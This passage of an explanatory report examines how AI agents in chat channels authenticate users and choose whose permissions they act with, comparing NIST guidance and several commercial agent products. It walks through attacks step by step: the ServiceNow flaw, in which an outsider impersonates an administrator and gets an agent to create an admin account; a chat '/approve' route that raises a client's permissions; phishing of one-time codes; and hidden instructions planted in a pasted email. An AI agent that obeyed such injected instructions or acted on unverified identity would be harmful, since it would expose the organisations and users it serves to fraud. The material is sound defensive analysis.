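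How much the extra access matters depends on what the agent can do in the group, and the severity ratings reflect this. The BlueBubbles advisory scores 4.3 out of 10, for allowing limited changes. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32027* (2026), which covers the general form of the flaw, scores 6.5, for allowing serious disclosure of information.

### The zero-trust objection

Some security specialists would object to basing permissions on channels at all. The zero trust approach to security gives nobody access merely because of where a request comes from. NIST's guide to it, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), states, "Network location alone does not imply trust." A request from inside the company's network has to meet the same requirements as one from outside.

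Older networks have been compared to an airport, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint is trusted in the boarding area. An attacker who gets past the checkpoint can move around freely. A staff chat room where every member can issue refunds has the same weakness.

OpenClaw's BlueBubbles connection once skipped the password for any request that came from the gateway's own machine. But operators often run a proxy, a program that receives internet traffic and passes it along, on that machine. As GitLab's entry explains, requests from outside then seemed to come from the machine itself, so they got in without a password.

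The objection is limited because Rose and colleagues wrote about networks, and applying their principle to chat rooms and email addresses extends it. They also exclude anonymous public services, because an organisation can't impose its internal policies on the general public. Zero trust therefore doesn't require the shop to demand a login before telling a visitor its opening hours.

One reply to the objection is to let a channel lower the permissions a proven identity would earn, but never raise them. Several of Rose and colleagues' own examples fit this rule, such as refusing requests from overseas internet addresses or showing only part of a data source to someone on a particular network.

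But they also describe systems that add up a score from many signals and grant access above a threshold, and they see advantages in them. Suppose a refund needs 70 points, a password is worth 50 and being on the office network is worth 25. Dana can issue refunds from the office but not from home. The shop has to decide what her password earns by itself before anyone can say whether the office raises her permissions or her home lowers them. If a password isn't good enough for refunds, being on the office network shouldn't make up the difference, because a thief who has the password may be able to get onto that network too.

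The rule also has to distinguish a channel's location from the evidence it supplies about who is asking. Users of a logged-in app get more permissions than users of the public chat because they have authenticated by logging in. A tablet should get no extra permissions for being in the shop's stockroom, but the shop can install a credential on it and let that device look up shelf locations. Rose and colleagues likewise accept that credentials on a company's own device can justify more confidence in a request.

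With that distinction, the rule works well, but the software has to apply it on every route a request can take. GitLab lists a flaw in which an OpenClaw client had permission to send messages but not to approve commands. A direct request to approve a command required the missing permission, but typing "/approve" in the chat worked because the chat feature passed the request on with its own, greater authority. The channel had raised the client's permissions, an example of what Hardy called the confused deputy.

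### An employee in the public chat

Suppose Dana opens the public chat from home and asks for a refund on order 4417. If she hasn't logged in, the agent should refuse, as it would for any anonymous user.

The decision is harder if Dana logs in with her staff account, because under zero trust the shop has no reason to treat her differently for using the public website. The shop could still sensibly leave the refund tool out of that chat so that nobody can misuse it there if an identity check fails. Dana would lose a minute switching to the staff app. If the public chat were her only way to reach the agent, the restriction would hinder her much more, and the shop would have a better case for allowing refunds there.

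### A guest in the staff room

Suppose the shop invites Omar, an outside designer, into a staff chat room for two weeks. The platform can confirm his account and his membership of the room, but neither makes him an employee. If the agent gives staff permissions to anyone who writes there, Omar gets them too. The agent should instead look up his permanent ID and give him only the permissions a contractor needs. OpenClaw's *Security* notes that a few of its workspace channels trust all members of the workspace by default, so the shop would have to check that setting before inviting him.

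Omar's presence should also affect what the agent tells Dana. She is entitled to see a customer's payment history, but if she asks for it in this room, Omar can read the reply. Rose and colleagues describe a similar mix of people at a company conference centre, where employees can reach internal systems while visitors get only internet access. This works on a network because each response goes to one device, but a chat room shows the reply to everyone. The agent should send the history to Dana privately or decline to give it.

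OpenClaw advises operators to judge a group by its members, not by the type of channel, and accepts that any member may use the agent in a private room of trusted people. This is good advice when the operator chooses the setting, but the membership can change afterward. If somebody invites Omar a month later, the setting lets him use the agent too. The shop could have its software check the membership list before each reply, or it could treat every room that admits guests as though a guest were already there. The second option is simpler and doesn't depend on an up-to-date list, but staff would have to keep a separate room, closed to guests, for customers' records.

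## How strongly a user has been authenticated

A channel may suggest that a message came from Dana in accounts, but the shop will want proof before its agent pays a refund for her. Software often stores the result of that proof as a single word, "verified", which can mean any of these:

- **Identity proofing** establishes, usually once, which real person stands behind an account. The shop did this when it hired Dana and looked at her passport.
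- **Authentication** checks that whoever is using the account now has its password, key or other credential. Dana goes through this each time she logs in.
- **An assertion** is a statement from one system to another that a login took place. The agent's software receives one when Dana opens the agent from the staff app.

Any of these can be strong while the others are weak. A customer who signed up under an invented name can protect the account with a strong security key. An employee whose passport the shop checked carefully can have a weak password. Even after a strong login, the staff app might send Dana's identity to the agent's software in an unsigned message that anyone could have written.

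NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) define a separate scale for each of the three, from level 1 to level 3. NIST wrote the guidelines mainly for US federal agencies, so the shop doesn't have to follow them, but they are useful for comparison.

### Identity proofing levels

Below the lowest level there is no identity proofing, so anyone can open an account under any name. At identity assurance level 1 (IAL1), the organisation checks the applicant's details against credible sources and takes some steps to confirm that they belong to the applicant. IAL2 requires more evidence and stricter checks that the evidence belongs to the applicant. At IAL3, a trained representative meets the applicant in person and records a biometric, such as a fingerprint.

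Most of the shop's customers don't need identity proofing. The shop has to know that the person asking about order 4417 placed it, but it doesn't need to verify their legal name. Authentication is enough for this because it gives what NIST calls reasonable assurance that today's user is the same one who used the service before.

Identity proofing matters more for staff, because the shop may need to hold a real person responsible for a refund. If someone talks an administrator into opening a staff account for a non-existent employee, every later login to that account will pass authentication.

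### Authentication levels

Authentication relies on factors: something the user knows (a password), has (a phone or a security key) or is (a fingerprint). NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* sets these requirements:

| | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the user controls the account's credentials | Basic | High | Very high |
| What the user needs | One factor, such as a password | Two different factors, such as a password and a code from an app | Two factors, one of them a cryptographic key that can't leave its device |
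| Resistance to phishing | Not required | The service must offer it | Required |
| Longest session before a new login | 30 days | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| Longest period of inactivity | No set limit | 1 hour | 15 minutes |

The 12-hour limit is a requirement, and the other times are recommendations. After an hour of inactivity at AAL2, Dana can resume her session with just a password or a fingerprint. At AAL3 she has to repeat the full login.

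Phishing resistance makes a large practical difference, because two factors don't necessarily provide it. An attacker can get past a password and a code like this:

1. Dana follows a link to a fake copy of the staff login page and types her password.
2. The attacker's software enters the password on the real page, which asks for the code from her phone.
3. The fake page asks Dana for the code, and she types that too.
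4. The attacker's software enters the code on the real page and is logged in as Dana.

The code was genuine and fresh, but nothing tied it to Dana's own session, so NIST doesn't count any code that a person types by hand as phishing-resistant. A security key that uses the web standard WebAuthn ties its response to the domain name of the site requesting it. A response made for the fake site fails on the real one, even if Dana doesn't notice the wrong address.

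Some common checks don't even reach AAL1. Customer service agents often ask for an order number and a postcode, but anyone who has seen the parcel's label may know both. NIST's list of acceptable methods doesn't include knowledge of such facts. NIST also rules out voice comparison altogether.

A service may treat an unexpected location as a sign of fraud and add checks. But according to NIST, such signals never change the assurance level of a login or substitute for an authentication factor. This is consistent with the rule that a channel may lower a person's permissions but never raise them.

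### Assertion levels

Dana probably logs in through an identity provider, a service that checks logins on behalf of several applications. The agent's software then never sees her password or key. It receives an assertion from the provider, and NIST has three federation assurance levels (FALs) for how well that exchange is protected:

- At FAL1, the provider signs the assertion and names the services that may accept it. There can be several.
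- At FAL2, the assertion is for one service only. That service must have started the exchange, under an agreement made beforehand, and must have strong protection against forged or captured assertions.
- At FAL3, Dana also has to prove directly to the receiving service that she controls a key or another authenticator. An attacker who has taken over the identity provider still can't get in as Dana without it.

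The receiving service wasn't involved in Dana's login or passport check, so it can't work out those levels. NIST therefore requires the provider to state them, either in each assertion or in the agreement between the two organisations. The provider may decline to make a claim about proofing or authentication, in which case the service must treat that level as unknown and can't assume even level 1.

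### What a login token contains

Many single sign-on systems use OpenID Connect, a login standard whose assertions are called ID tokens. The fields of a token are called claims, and three of them describe the login:

| Claim | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `amr` | The methods used | A password and a one-time code |
| `acr` | The level or class of authentication achieved | A value that the shop and its provider have agreed means AAL2 |
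| `auth_time` | When the user last authenticated | 9:02 this morning |

Providers don't always include these claims, so the shop may have to ask for them. It also has to agree with the provider on what the `acr` values mean, since the same value can mean different things at different providers.

If the agent's software looks only at when a token was issued, it can mistake an old login for a new one. NIST's *Session Management* points out that a user's session with an application can expire while their session with the identity provider is still running. If this happens to Dana, the application asks the provider for a new assertion, and the provider can issue one without asking her for anything. A token issued at four in the afternoon may therefore describe a login from nine in the morning.

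Many integrations discard all this and pass on only a name or an email address. Suppose the staff app sends the agent's software only Dana's email address. The software can't determine whether she used a security key or a weak password, or whether she logged in five minutes or three weeks ago. It can't even determine whether she logged in at all, unless the message is signed or arrives over a connection that only the staff app can use.

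The `email_verified` claim in OpenID Connect records only that the provider confirmed at some point that the user controlled the email address. It can't be used to judge how strongly the user was authenticated for the current login.

Organisations also reassign email addresses. If Dana leaves the shop and a new employee with the same name gets her address, an agent that recognises people by email will give the new employee Dana's access. Under OpenID Connect, services should recognise a user by the provider's identifier and the user's permanent ID at that provider. At FAL2 and above, NIST forbids putting email addresses in the identifiers that providers pass on. The reason is probably privacy, but the ban also discourages services from recognising people by email.

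### Account linking

Dana might write to the agent from her staff chat account, while her permission to issue refunds belongs to her account in the order system. Account linking treats both accounts as belonging to the same person. NIST's *Glossary* defines account linking more narrowly, as associating several identifiers from identity providers with one account at the service that relies on those providers.

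A safe way to link Dana's chat account to her order-system account is to have her log in to the order system from a page she opened through chat. She then proves control of both accounts at about the same time. A quicker way is to look for an order-system account with the same email address. This is popular because it requires no effort from Dana, but its safety depends entirely on how the software learned the address.

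The link also lasts, so a single mistake gives an impostor continuing access, as it did when OpenClaw stored the wrong permanent ID.

### The ServiceNow flaw

Companies use ServiceNow's platform to run internal services such as IT support. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, can take messages from other programs, including Slack and Microsoft Teams, so employees can order a laptop or report a fault without logging in to ServiceNow. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found a flaw (CVE-2025-12420) that let an outsider use this route to act as any user.

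AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability* describes two checks on messages that reach ServiceNow through an integration. A secret string, which works like a password for the connecting program, shows that the message comes from an approved integration. A linking step then matches the person writing to a ServiceNow account.

When ServiceNow extended the chatbot to work with AI agents, it added new connections in which both checks were weak. They used a secret that never changed and was the same for every customer, so anyone who learned it could contact the chatbot of any company where the connections were active. That person then needed only an existing user's email address to be linked to that user's account.

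An attack would have gone like this:

1. An outsider with the shared secret contacts a company's chatbot.
2. The outsider gives the email address of one of the company's administrators.
3. The software links the outsider to the administrator's account.
4. The outsider asks for an AI agent to do something, and the agent does it with the administrator's rights.

Even if the company had required single sign-on and two-factor authentication for all its staff, neither would have helped, because they protected the ordinary login, which this route bypassed.

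Costello reports that the false identity alone had limited effect. An impostor could message human support staff in somebody else's name, but the replies went to an address the impostor didn't control. AI agents made the flaw much more serious. Costello found an internal workflow that could start any active agent the impersonated user had permission to run, even if the company had never made that agent available in a chat channel. ServiceNow supplied one example agent to everyone who installed the application, and that agent could create records of any kind. Costello used it to create a new account and make it an administrator.

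The agent asked for confirmation before each of these steps, but the impostor could give it because the software accepted confirmation from the same false identity that had made the request. An approval protects against an impostor only if it comes from someone else or requires fresh proof of identity.

Like the hotel clerk who accepted the forged passport, the software applied the correct permissions but authenticated the user poorly. The administrator was entitled to create accounts, so better permission rules would have limited the damage only by reducing what a real administrator could do through the agent.

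AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October for most of the customers whose systems it hosts, and supplied updates to those who run their own. GCVE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026), the public record of the flaw, dates from 12 January. It includes severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from ServiceNow and 9.8 from the US National Vulnerability Database, which used an older version of the scoring system. That month, The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. This is only partly reassuring, because an impostor's actions would have appeared under a real user's name.

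ServiceNow immediately replaced the secret and removed the example agent. AppOmni warns that companies may have made the same design choices in connections they built themselves. It mainly recommends requiring a second factor when linking accounts, preferably from an authenticator app rather than a text message. Changing the relevant setting isn't enough, because the script that links the accounts must also perform the check.

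AppOmni, which sells security products for ServiceNow, calls the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, a claim that is hard to assess. But the recommendation is sound, because a second factor would have stopped the impostor at the third step. Giving each customer a different secret would have helped less, since anyone who obtained one company's secret could still have acted as any of that company's users.

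### Why the weakest step decides

Dana's identity may pass through several steps before it reaches the agent. She logs in, the identity provider sends an assertion, and a link connects her chat account to her account in the order system. An impostor who defeats any one of these steps can get the agent's software to treat the impostor's requests as Dana's.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose an impostor has a 1% chance of getting past the login, a 1% chance of forging the assertion and a 20% chance of fooling the account link. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is

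1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80) ≈ 21.6%.

If the shop made the login perfect, the figure would fall only to 20.8%. A series of steps is therefore no stronger than its weakest step, and each added step weakens it slightly.

NIST applies this rule to assertions that pass through an intermediary. If any part of the path meets only FAL1, the whole path counts as FAL1. NIST also never lets a session count as stronger than the login that started it. NIST doesn't state the rule for account linking, but the same reasoning applies. If Dana logs in to the staff chat with a security key and the shop has linked that account to the order system by email address alone, the agent should treat her refund request as coming from someone who supplied only an email address.

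When checks are instead made side by side, an impostor has to pass all of them. If an impostor has a 10% chance of stealing Dana's password and an independent 10% chance of stealing her phone, the chance of stealing both is 1%. Two-factor login and the additional check at FAL3 both rely on this.

The lower chance depends on the two checks being independent. Suppose the second check is a code sent to Dana's mailbox, and she can reset her password through the same mailbox. A thief who gets into the mailbox can then pass both checks, so the chance goes back up to 10%.

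Sometimes a user can choose between several ways in, and then the impostor will choose the easiest. Account recovery is the usual example. To recover an account that supports AAL2, NIST requires one of the following:

- two recovery codes obtained by different methods
- one recovery code and a working authenticator
- a repeat of the identity proofing, if the account had any

Without such a rule, someone could bypass the second factor by saying "I've lost my phone." ServiceNow's customers unknowingly had this problem, because the chatbot was an easier way in than the login they had secured.

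### Codes sent by email

A customer who asks the shop's public web chat to change a delivery address may not want to leave the chat to log in. A common solution is for the agent to email her a code, which she types into the chat. *Enable OTP-Based User Authentication in Agentforce with MuleSoft* (NJ and TV, 2025) shows how to build this for Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product.

One design divides an agent's actions into public ones, such as explaining the returns policy, and private ones, such as making a purchase or changing an appointment. To unlock the private actions, the customer gives her name and email address and confirms them. A separate program then creates a code, emails it to her and stores it with the ID of the chat session. She has 90 seconds to type it in. The same program compares her entry with the stored code, and the system blocks private actions until they match. It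 is a good feature of the design that the language model doesn't decide whether the code is right.

NIST's guidelines rule out email for sending login codes, because a mailbox may be protected by only a password and because attackers may intercept or redirect a message on its way. Making the code expire after 90 seconds doesn't solve either problem. A thief who is already reading the mailbox can copy the code in that time.

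NIST does allow emailed codes for confirming that an address belongs to someone and for recovering an account. A shop could fairly object that this is inconsistent, because a thief with access to a customer's mailbox can already get into a password-only account that can be recovered with a single emailed code. NIST permits such recovery for accounts that never go above AAL1 and have had no identity proofing. For those accounts, an emailed code in the chat adds little risk beyond what the shop has already accepted. The objection fails for accounts with two factors, where an emailed code would let the thief bypass the second one.

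An emailed code is reasonable evidence that the person in the chat can read a particular mailbox right now. Requiring one would stop a stranger who knows only the customer's name and order number. But the code would be a poor basis for sending a refund to a new card, and it shouldn't give anyone an employee's permissions.

In the Salesforce design, the customer supplies the email address herself, and the guide's steps don't include comparing it with the address on her account. Without that comparison, an impostor could give the customer's name and their own email address, receive a code and pass. A shop that copies the design should have the software look up the account first and send the code only to the address stored there.

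The shop also needs a limit on wrong guesses. NIST allows at most 100 failures in a row per account, and asking for a new code must not restart the count. If the agent counted failures separately for each chat, an attacker could keep guessing by opening a new one.

When a request arrives by email, sending a code to the same mailbox helps against a forged "From" line, since the forger never sees the code, but not against the thief writing from Dana's own mailbox, who can read it. The shop would do better to send her a link to the staff app and have her log in there. As with any typed code, customers who get used to typing the guide's codes into a chat window may also type them into a fake one.

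### What a strong login can't show

Even at AAL3, a login shows only that somebody had the right key and activated it. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap in the keys that programs use, and proposes adding a biometric check of the agent's owner and a cryptographic proof of which program is running. This would make it harder for anyone but the owner to use the agent, but the owner could still be careless, dishonest or under pressure.

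NIST uses the term "authentication intent" to mean that the user responded deliberately to a request to log in, for example by pressing a button on a security key. This makes it harder for malware to use the key without the user's knowledge. The term can easily mislead because it refers only to the login. If Dana presses the button at nine o'clock, she has agreed to log in, but not to a refund that the agent decides to pay at eleven.

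Dana may also lend her credentials to a colleague. NIST states that its levels aren't meant to prevent this and that few technical controls can detect it. A login also can't show whether someone is standing behind Dana and telling her what to type, because her key and fingerprint work the same either way. The shop can reduce the harm by limiting refund sizes or requiring a second employee to approve large refunds, since these measures don't depend on Dana acting freely.

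An attacker can also target the session after login. Dana's browser keeps a session secret, often in a cookie, so that she doesn't have to prove her identity again with every message. Someone who copies that secret may be able to continue her session from another computer without her password or key. NIST describes newer methods that tie a session to a key on the user's device, which makes a copied secret much less useful. Short time limits also help, but only by reducing how long a thief can use the session.

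A related problem arises when an agent works in the background. Dana might ask the agent to chase unpaid invoices and then go home. The agent continues with an access token, a credential that lets a program use a service on her behalf. According to NIST, such a token can remain valid long after the user has left, so a service mustn't treat it as a sign that she is present. If the agent reaches a decision that needs her agreement, it can't treat the token as that agreement.

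Finally, Dana's login authenticates her, but not everything she gives the agent. Suppose she logs in with her security key and pastes in a supplier's email that contains hidden instructions to change the supplier's bank details. Dana is strongly authenticated, but a stranger wrote part of her message. If the agent's software labels the whole message with Dana's authentication level, the stranger's instructions get the same permissions as her own.

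## Whose permissions the agent uses

Even when the shop is certain that the person asking for a refund is Dana, it has to decide which account the agent will use to issue the refund. The order system checks the access rights of the account that makes the tool call. That account is the agent's running identity, and it doesn't have to be Dana's.

Who may start the agent is a separate question from whose permissions it uses. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* explains that its product has one setting for who can invoke an agent and another for the identity the agent runs under. A shop could restrict its agent to employees, but if the agent runs under a powerful account, even the newest employee could order any refund.

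### Four choices

The agent can use the requester's account, the account of whoever built it, or an account of its own, usually a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The shop can also limit the agent to actions that both it and the requester are allowed to take.

Suppose Dana can issue refunds and change suppliers' bank details, while Omar, the outside designer, can do neither. The agent's own account can issue refunds but can't change bank details. Priya, the administrator who built the agent, can do both.

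| Permissions the agent uses | Dana asks for a refund | Omar asks for a refund | Dana's request leads to a change of bank details |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requester's | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| The agent's own | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| The builder's | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Only those that requester and agent share | Allowed | Refused | Refused |

The last column matters if Dana pastes in a supplier's email that contains hidden instructions. An agent with all her permissions can carry out those instructions, while an agent with its own account can't. However, the agent with its own account is a confused deputy, because it will pay a refund for Omar even though he doesn't have permission to pay one himself.

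Using the builder's account combines both problems, and the order system's records will show Priya's name on everything. This can easily happen by accident when a builder connects the agent to a service while logged in as themselves. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026) gives an example from Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for the workplace chat service Slack. For services such as Google Drive, the agent reused the login of the administrator who had connected the service, no matter who in the channel made the request. An administrator can avoid this by connecting a separate Drive account created for the agent.

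Only the last row is right in all three columns. That approach requires the requester to have an account, so the shop has to write its own list of what anonymous visitors may do.

### Delegation and impersonation

The shop also has to decide whose name goes into the records. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard for trading one access token for another, distinguish two ways for a program to act for a person:

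- In impersonation, the order system receives a token that identifies only Dana. As far as it can tell, it is dealing with her.
- In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity. The token can name Dana as the person whose rights are in use and the agent as the one acting for her.

If the agent acts purely on its own behalf, neither term applies, and the records show only the agent.

Suppose the shop finds 30 unexplained refunds under Dana's name. If the agent impersonates her, the shop can't tell from the order system's records whether Dana or the agent issued them. South calls this a "black hole for accountability" and wants agents to stop impersonating users. If the token names both Dana and the agent, the order system could also apply a stricter limit to refunds that Dana makes through the agent.

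Delegation doesn't impose such limits by itself, since an order system can receive both names and check only one. McGuinness (2026) also points out in the draft proposal *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that the standards provide no consistent way to record who is acting for whom across the different kinds of token.

### Running as the person who asked

Salesforce's Agentforce chooses which user an agent runs as based on the channel. In channels where people have to log in to Salesforce, agents for employees act "logged in as the user who prompted them", according to *Employee Agents*. Salesforce explains in its training material that a manager and a junior employee can therefore use the same agent and see different amounts of data.

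A public web chat has no user login for the agent to use, so Agentforce uses a dedicated account called the agent user, which has the same permissions for every visitor. To help any customer who proves her identity, the agent user must be able to read every customer's orders, so its permissions can't stop one customer from seeing another's. The tool that looks up orders must prevent this by returning only the orders of the customer who passed the identity check.

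Even on channels with a login, the shop can't assume that the user's limits apply to every tool. Obsidian Security, which sells security software, warns that developers can write Agentforce actions to run in "system mode", which ignores those limits. Anyone who can invoke the agent can then use those actions with far more access than they normally have. The shop should therefore test each tool from an account with few permissions.

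Salesforce also lets outside agents connect, and their calls too always run as a logged-in user. Salesforce's *Headless Doesn’t Mean Ungoverned* rules out a shared service account because Salesforce would lose the limits on each user and the record of who did what. It also recommends giving the agent only the permissions its listed tasks require. This is good advice, but it is hard to follow when the agent runs as Dana, because hiding payment histories from the agent hides them from her too. Salesforce offers a separate product that can restrict individual tool calls.

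Mattermost, a workplace chat program, applies the requester's permissions in shared rooms. In an example from Mattermost's *Multiplayer Tool Calling*, Maya asks the agent to look up a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work, while her colleague Raj is in the room. The agent uses the Jira login of Maya, the "initiator", so it can find only what she could find herself. Raj might get a different result from the same request.

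Unless an administrator has set the tool to run automatically, the call won't run until Maya approves it. Nobody else can approve it for her, not even an administrator, and Mattermost's server checks the ID of whoever clicks the button. If Raj could approve the call, he would be deciding what happens under Maya's name.

This rule protects Maya from her colleagues and gives her a chance to catch the agent's mistakes. Like the confirmations in the ServiceNow flaw, it doesn't stop an impostor using her account.

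Tools that connect with one shared API key instead of personal logins are an exception. Mattermost still controls whether the call happens, but the key determines what the call can do. An administrator who adds such a tool gives everyone in the room the key's permissions for that tool.

### Requiring both sets of permissions

Microsoft uses the shared-permissions rule in Business Central, its software for running a company's accounts, sales and stock. An agent there is a user with permissions of its own. When a person schedules a task, the agent gets only the permissions that both of them hold:

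effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

In Microsoft's example, the agent can't delete customers because it lacks permission, even though the user has it. The agent does have permission to read the list of items for sale, but it can't read the list because the user lacks that permission. The shop can therefore restrict the agent without restricting Dana, which it couldn't do when the agent ran as her.

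A weakness of Microsoft's version, which is still in preview, is that if the agent stops to ask for help, the task continues with the permissions of whoever answers. Suppose a trainee schedules a clean-up of customer records, and the agent asks whether two entries are the same person. Dana says yes. The rest of the task runs with the permissions that she and the agent both have, although she may have thought she was just answering a small question.

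Mattermost avoids this by never passing a request to another person, but the work then stops whenever the initiator is away. A company that wants Microsoft's flexibility could show Dana the remaining steps before she answers, or apply her permissions only to the step she was asked about.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, extend the shared-permissions rule to agents that pass work to other agents. An agent may open a document only if it meets three conditions:

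1. A user who may open the document has delegated authority to the agent, directly or through other agents.
2. The agent is currently working in a part of the organisation where access to the document is permissible.
3. The delegation covers that document.

Ibrahim and Li want every agent to act only on a user's delegation. In their example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour, after which the agent loses access to Bob's folder but Bob keeps his. Some products break this requirement by having the agent rely entirely on its own account.

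### Giving the agent its own account

Glean sells workplace search and agents. By default, its agents run with the permissions of whoever invokes them. According to Glean's *Agent identity*, an administrator can instead create a service credential for a particular system, which a builder can attach to an agent. Everyone who invokes the agent then gets the same permissions in that system. The administrator also chooses who may use agents that depend on the credential.

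Glean offers a good reason to give an agent its own account. If an agent can fetch only what the requester can already see, a company may end up giving many people direct access to a system just so they can get occasional answers from it. One narrow account for the agent may expose less. An executive's agent also doesn't need all of the executive's access. The audit log names the agent as the author of each action and separately records the user or schedule that started it.

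Claude Tag ties the agent's identity to the place where people talk to it. According to Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026), each private channel has its own identity, while public channels share one for the whole workspace. Administrators choose which tools and code repositories Claude can use in each place, and all members of a channel get the same access by default. In one-to-one direct messages, Claude instead uses the tools and permissions of the person writing to it.

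An agent with its own account can undermine rules that require two people. GitHub, a service for storing and reviewing code, doesn't let people approve their own proposed changes. But Claude is the author of the changes it proposes, so if a project requires only one approval, the person who asked for a change can approve it alone. Anthropic suggests requiring two approvals, or adding an automatic check that requires a second approval only for Claude's changes.

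The shop could have the same problem with refunds. If staff aren't allowed to approve their own refund requests and the agent submits Dana's request under its own account, the order system will let Dana approve it. The order system needs a record of who asked for the refund as well as which account submitted the request.

### One request in five products

Suppose Ben works in customer service and shares a chat room with the shop's developers. He has no access to the repository that holds the website's code. He asks the agent to read it and explain how the site calculates discounts.

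The table assumes that any account the agent has can read the repository. Business Central and Agentforce aren't mainly tools for reading code, so their rows show what their permission rules would produce in this case.

| Product | Whose permissions apply | Can the agent read the code for Ben? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce | Ben's, since he has logged in | No | The tool runs in system mode |
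| Microsoft Business Central | Those that Ben and the agent share | No | Someone with access answers a question from the agent |
| Mattermost | Ben's | No | The tool uses a shared API key |
| Glean | Ben's, by default | No | The agent has a service credential for the repository |
| Claude Tag | The channel's | Yes, if an administrator has granted the repository to the channel | Ben asks in a direct message |

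Four of the five refuse Ben in their usual configuration, but each could let him in under certain settings or circumstances, so a shop can't tell from the product's name alone what its agent will do for him.

### Anthropic's case for channel identity

Anthropic calls the result in the last row "unusual" but necessary for agents that work independently and serve several people at once, and it gives two main reasons.

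The first is that agents keep working after the requester has logged off, running scheduled tasks and responding to events. This is a good reason not to depend on a person's live session, but it doesn't show that the agent needs separate permissions. Business Central can run a task with the permissions of whoever scheduled it, without that person directing each step. However, the work then depends on one employee. If Dana schedules a nightly job and later leaves the shop, the job should lose her access, and somebody else will have to take it over.

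The second reason is that several people may direct the agent together. Anthropic's example is a channel where three engineers and a product manager are fixing a fault. One engineer might ask Claude to find the cause, another might send it to a different repository, and the manager might ask for a summary. If Claude used the first engineer's permissions throughout, everyone else would be directing an agent with her access. Changing permissions with every message might leave it unable to finish what it had started. This is the stronger of the two reasons. South also found in 2025 that no popular protocol supported agents shared by a group.

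Keeping personal logins out of the channel has another advantage. Nobody can use the channel's shared access to reach a colleague's private documents.

But Anthropic has since allowed Claude to use the requester's permissions in channels. If Ben asks Claude to find a free half-hour in his calendar, Claude can ask him, in a prompt only he can see, whether it may use his own connection. According to Anthropic, the work then runs with Ben's permissions and is logged under his name. Other people's requests in the same thread never use his connection. Personal permissions can therefore work in a shared channel when a task clearly belongs to one person, and the argument for a channel identity is strongest when the work is joint.

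### The objection that members gain access

The main objection is that Ben can get the agent to read code he isn't allowed to read. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, calls this "authorization laundering". Curity's *AI Agent Access Control* adds that when the agent is used in a channel, the connected systems never receive the requester's identity along with the agent's, so they can't base a decision on who asked. Curity sells software that puts both identities in one token, but its criticism is accurate.

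Ben's access may be intentional. The shop may be willing to let customer service learn how discounts work without giving everyone there an account on the code server. Access like his is dangerous when nobody intended to give it.

In Claude Tag, people can gain access to tools by joining or renaming a channel. Anyone can join a public channel in most Slack workspaces. Anthropic's *Configure per-channel access* warns that if an administrator grants a tool to such a channel, the rules for joining the channel determine who can use the tool. Administrators can also grant tools to every channel whose name matches a pattern, such as names beginning with "inc-" for incidents. Anyone who can rename a channel that Claude is in can then give the channel those tools by changing its name to match.

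Anthropic's first reply is that administrators can limit each channel to what its least-privileged member may do. Strictly, this means limiting it to what all the members may do, since Ben and Dana may each have access that the other lacks. If C is the channel's access and P₁ to Pₙ are the permissions of its n members, nobody gains anything as long as

C ⊆ P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ.

South gives similar advice, which is to keep an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will read its output.

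This is hard to keep true, because each new member can only shrink the right-hand side, and an administrator then has to shrink C to match. If Ben joins the accounts room, the agent there has to lose access to payment histories, and Dana loses a useful tool. Claude Tag handles one case automatically: by default, it switches Claude off in any channel that includes a Slack guest. That rule would apply to Omar but not to Ben, who is an ordinary member of the workspace.

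The reply also conflicts with Anthropic's report, in the same post, that the teams getting the most from Claude grant it "generous access from the start". An administrator can follow both pieces of advice only in a channel whose members all have broad and similar permissions. For the shop, that means using small private channels for sensitive work and giving the agent very little access in channels everybody uses.

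On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, administrators can also decide which roles may use Claude. This limits who has access, but everyone with access in a given channel gets the same permissions.

Anthropic's second reply is a planned check on the requester. Claude would act only if the channel's settings and the requester's own permissions both allowed it, which is the rule Business Central uses. Ben's request would then fail. Anthropic announced the check in June 2026, but in December it still presented it as an advantage that what Claude can do in a channel "never changes based on who asked".

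Anthropic already makes a check like this for direct messages at companies that run GitHub on their own servers. Claude will work on a repository on those servers only if both the sender's account and Claude's GitHub app have access to it. The same check could work in channels, but it would depend on correctly linking Ben's Slack account to his GitHub account.

The Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to set permissions as if the planned check didn't exist. That is sensible, because the check can't undo a disclosure that has already happened.

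### When no person is asking

When a nightly job or another program starts the agent, the agent may have no requester whose permissions it can use. In *Allow agents to have permissions, user or a role*, marcus_johansson notes that in the website software Drupal, agents started by a timer run as an anonymous user and may have too few permissions to do their work. Giving the agent a powerful service account is an obvious fix, but it may be unwise.

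Mattermost has a better rule for messages posted by bots:

1. By default, a bot's message doesn't start any tools, even if it mentions the agent.
2. A bot can opt in by adding a special property to its message.
3. The agent then gets only the tools that an administrator has already cleared to run in any room without approval.
4. Mattermost removes every other tool before the agent starts, because a bot can't give approval.

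If a scheduled job needs one of the removed tools, an administrator can approve that tool after a security review, or a person can stay involved in the job. For example, the shop's nightly job for unpaid bills could read overdue invoices and send a standard reminder, using a service account that can do nothing else. Cancelling a debt would require Dana's involvement.

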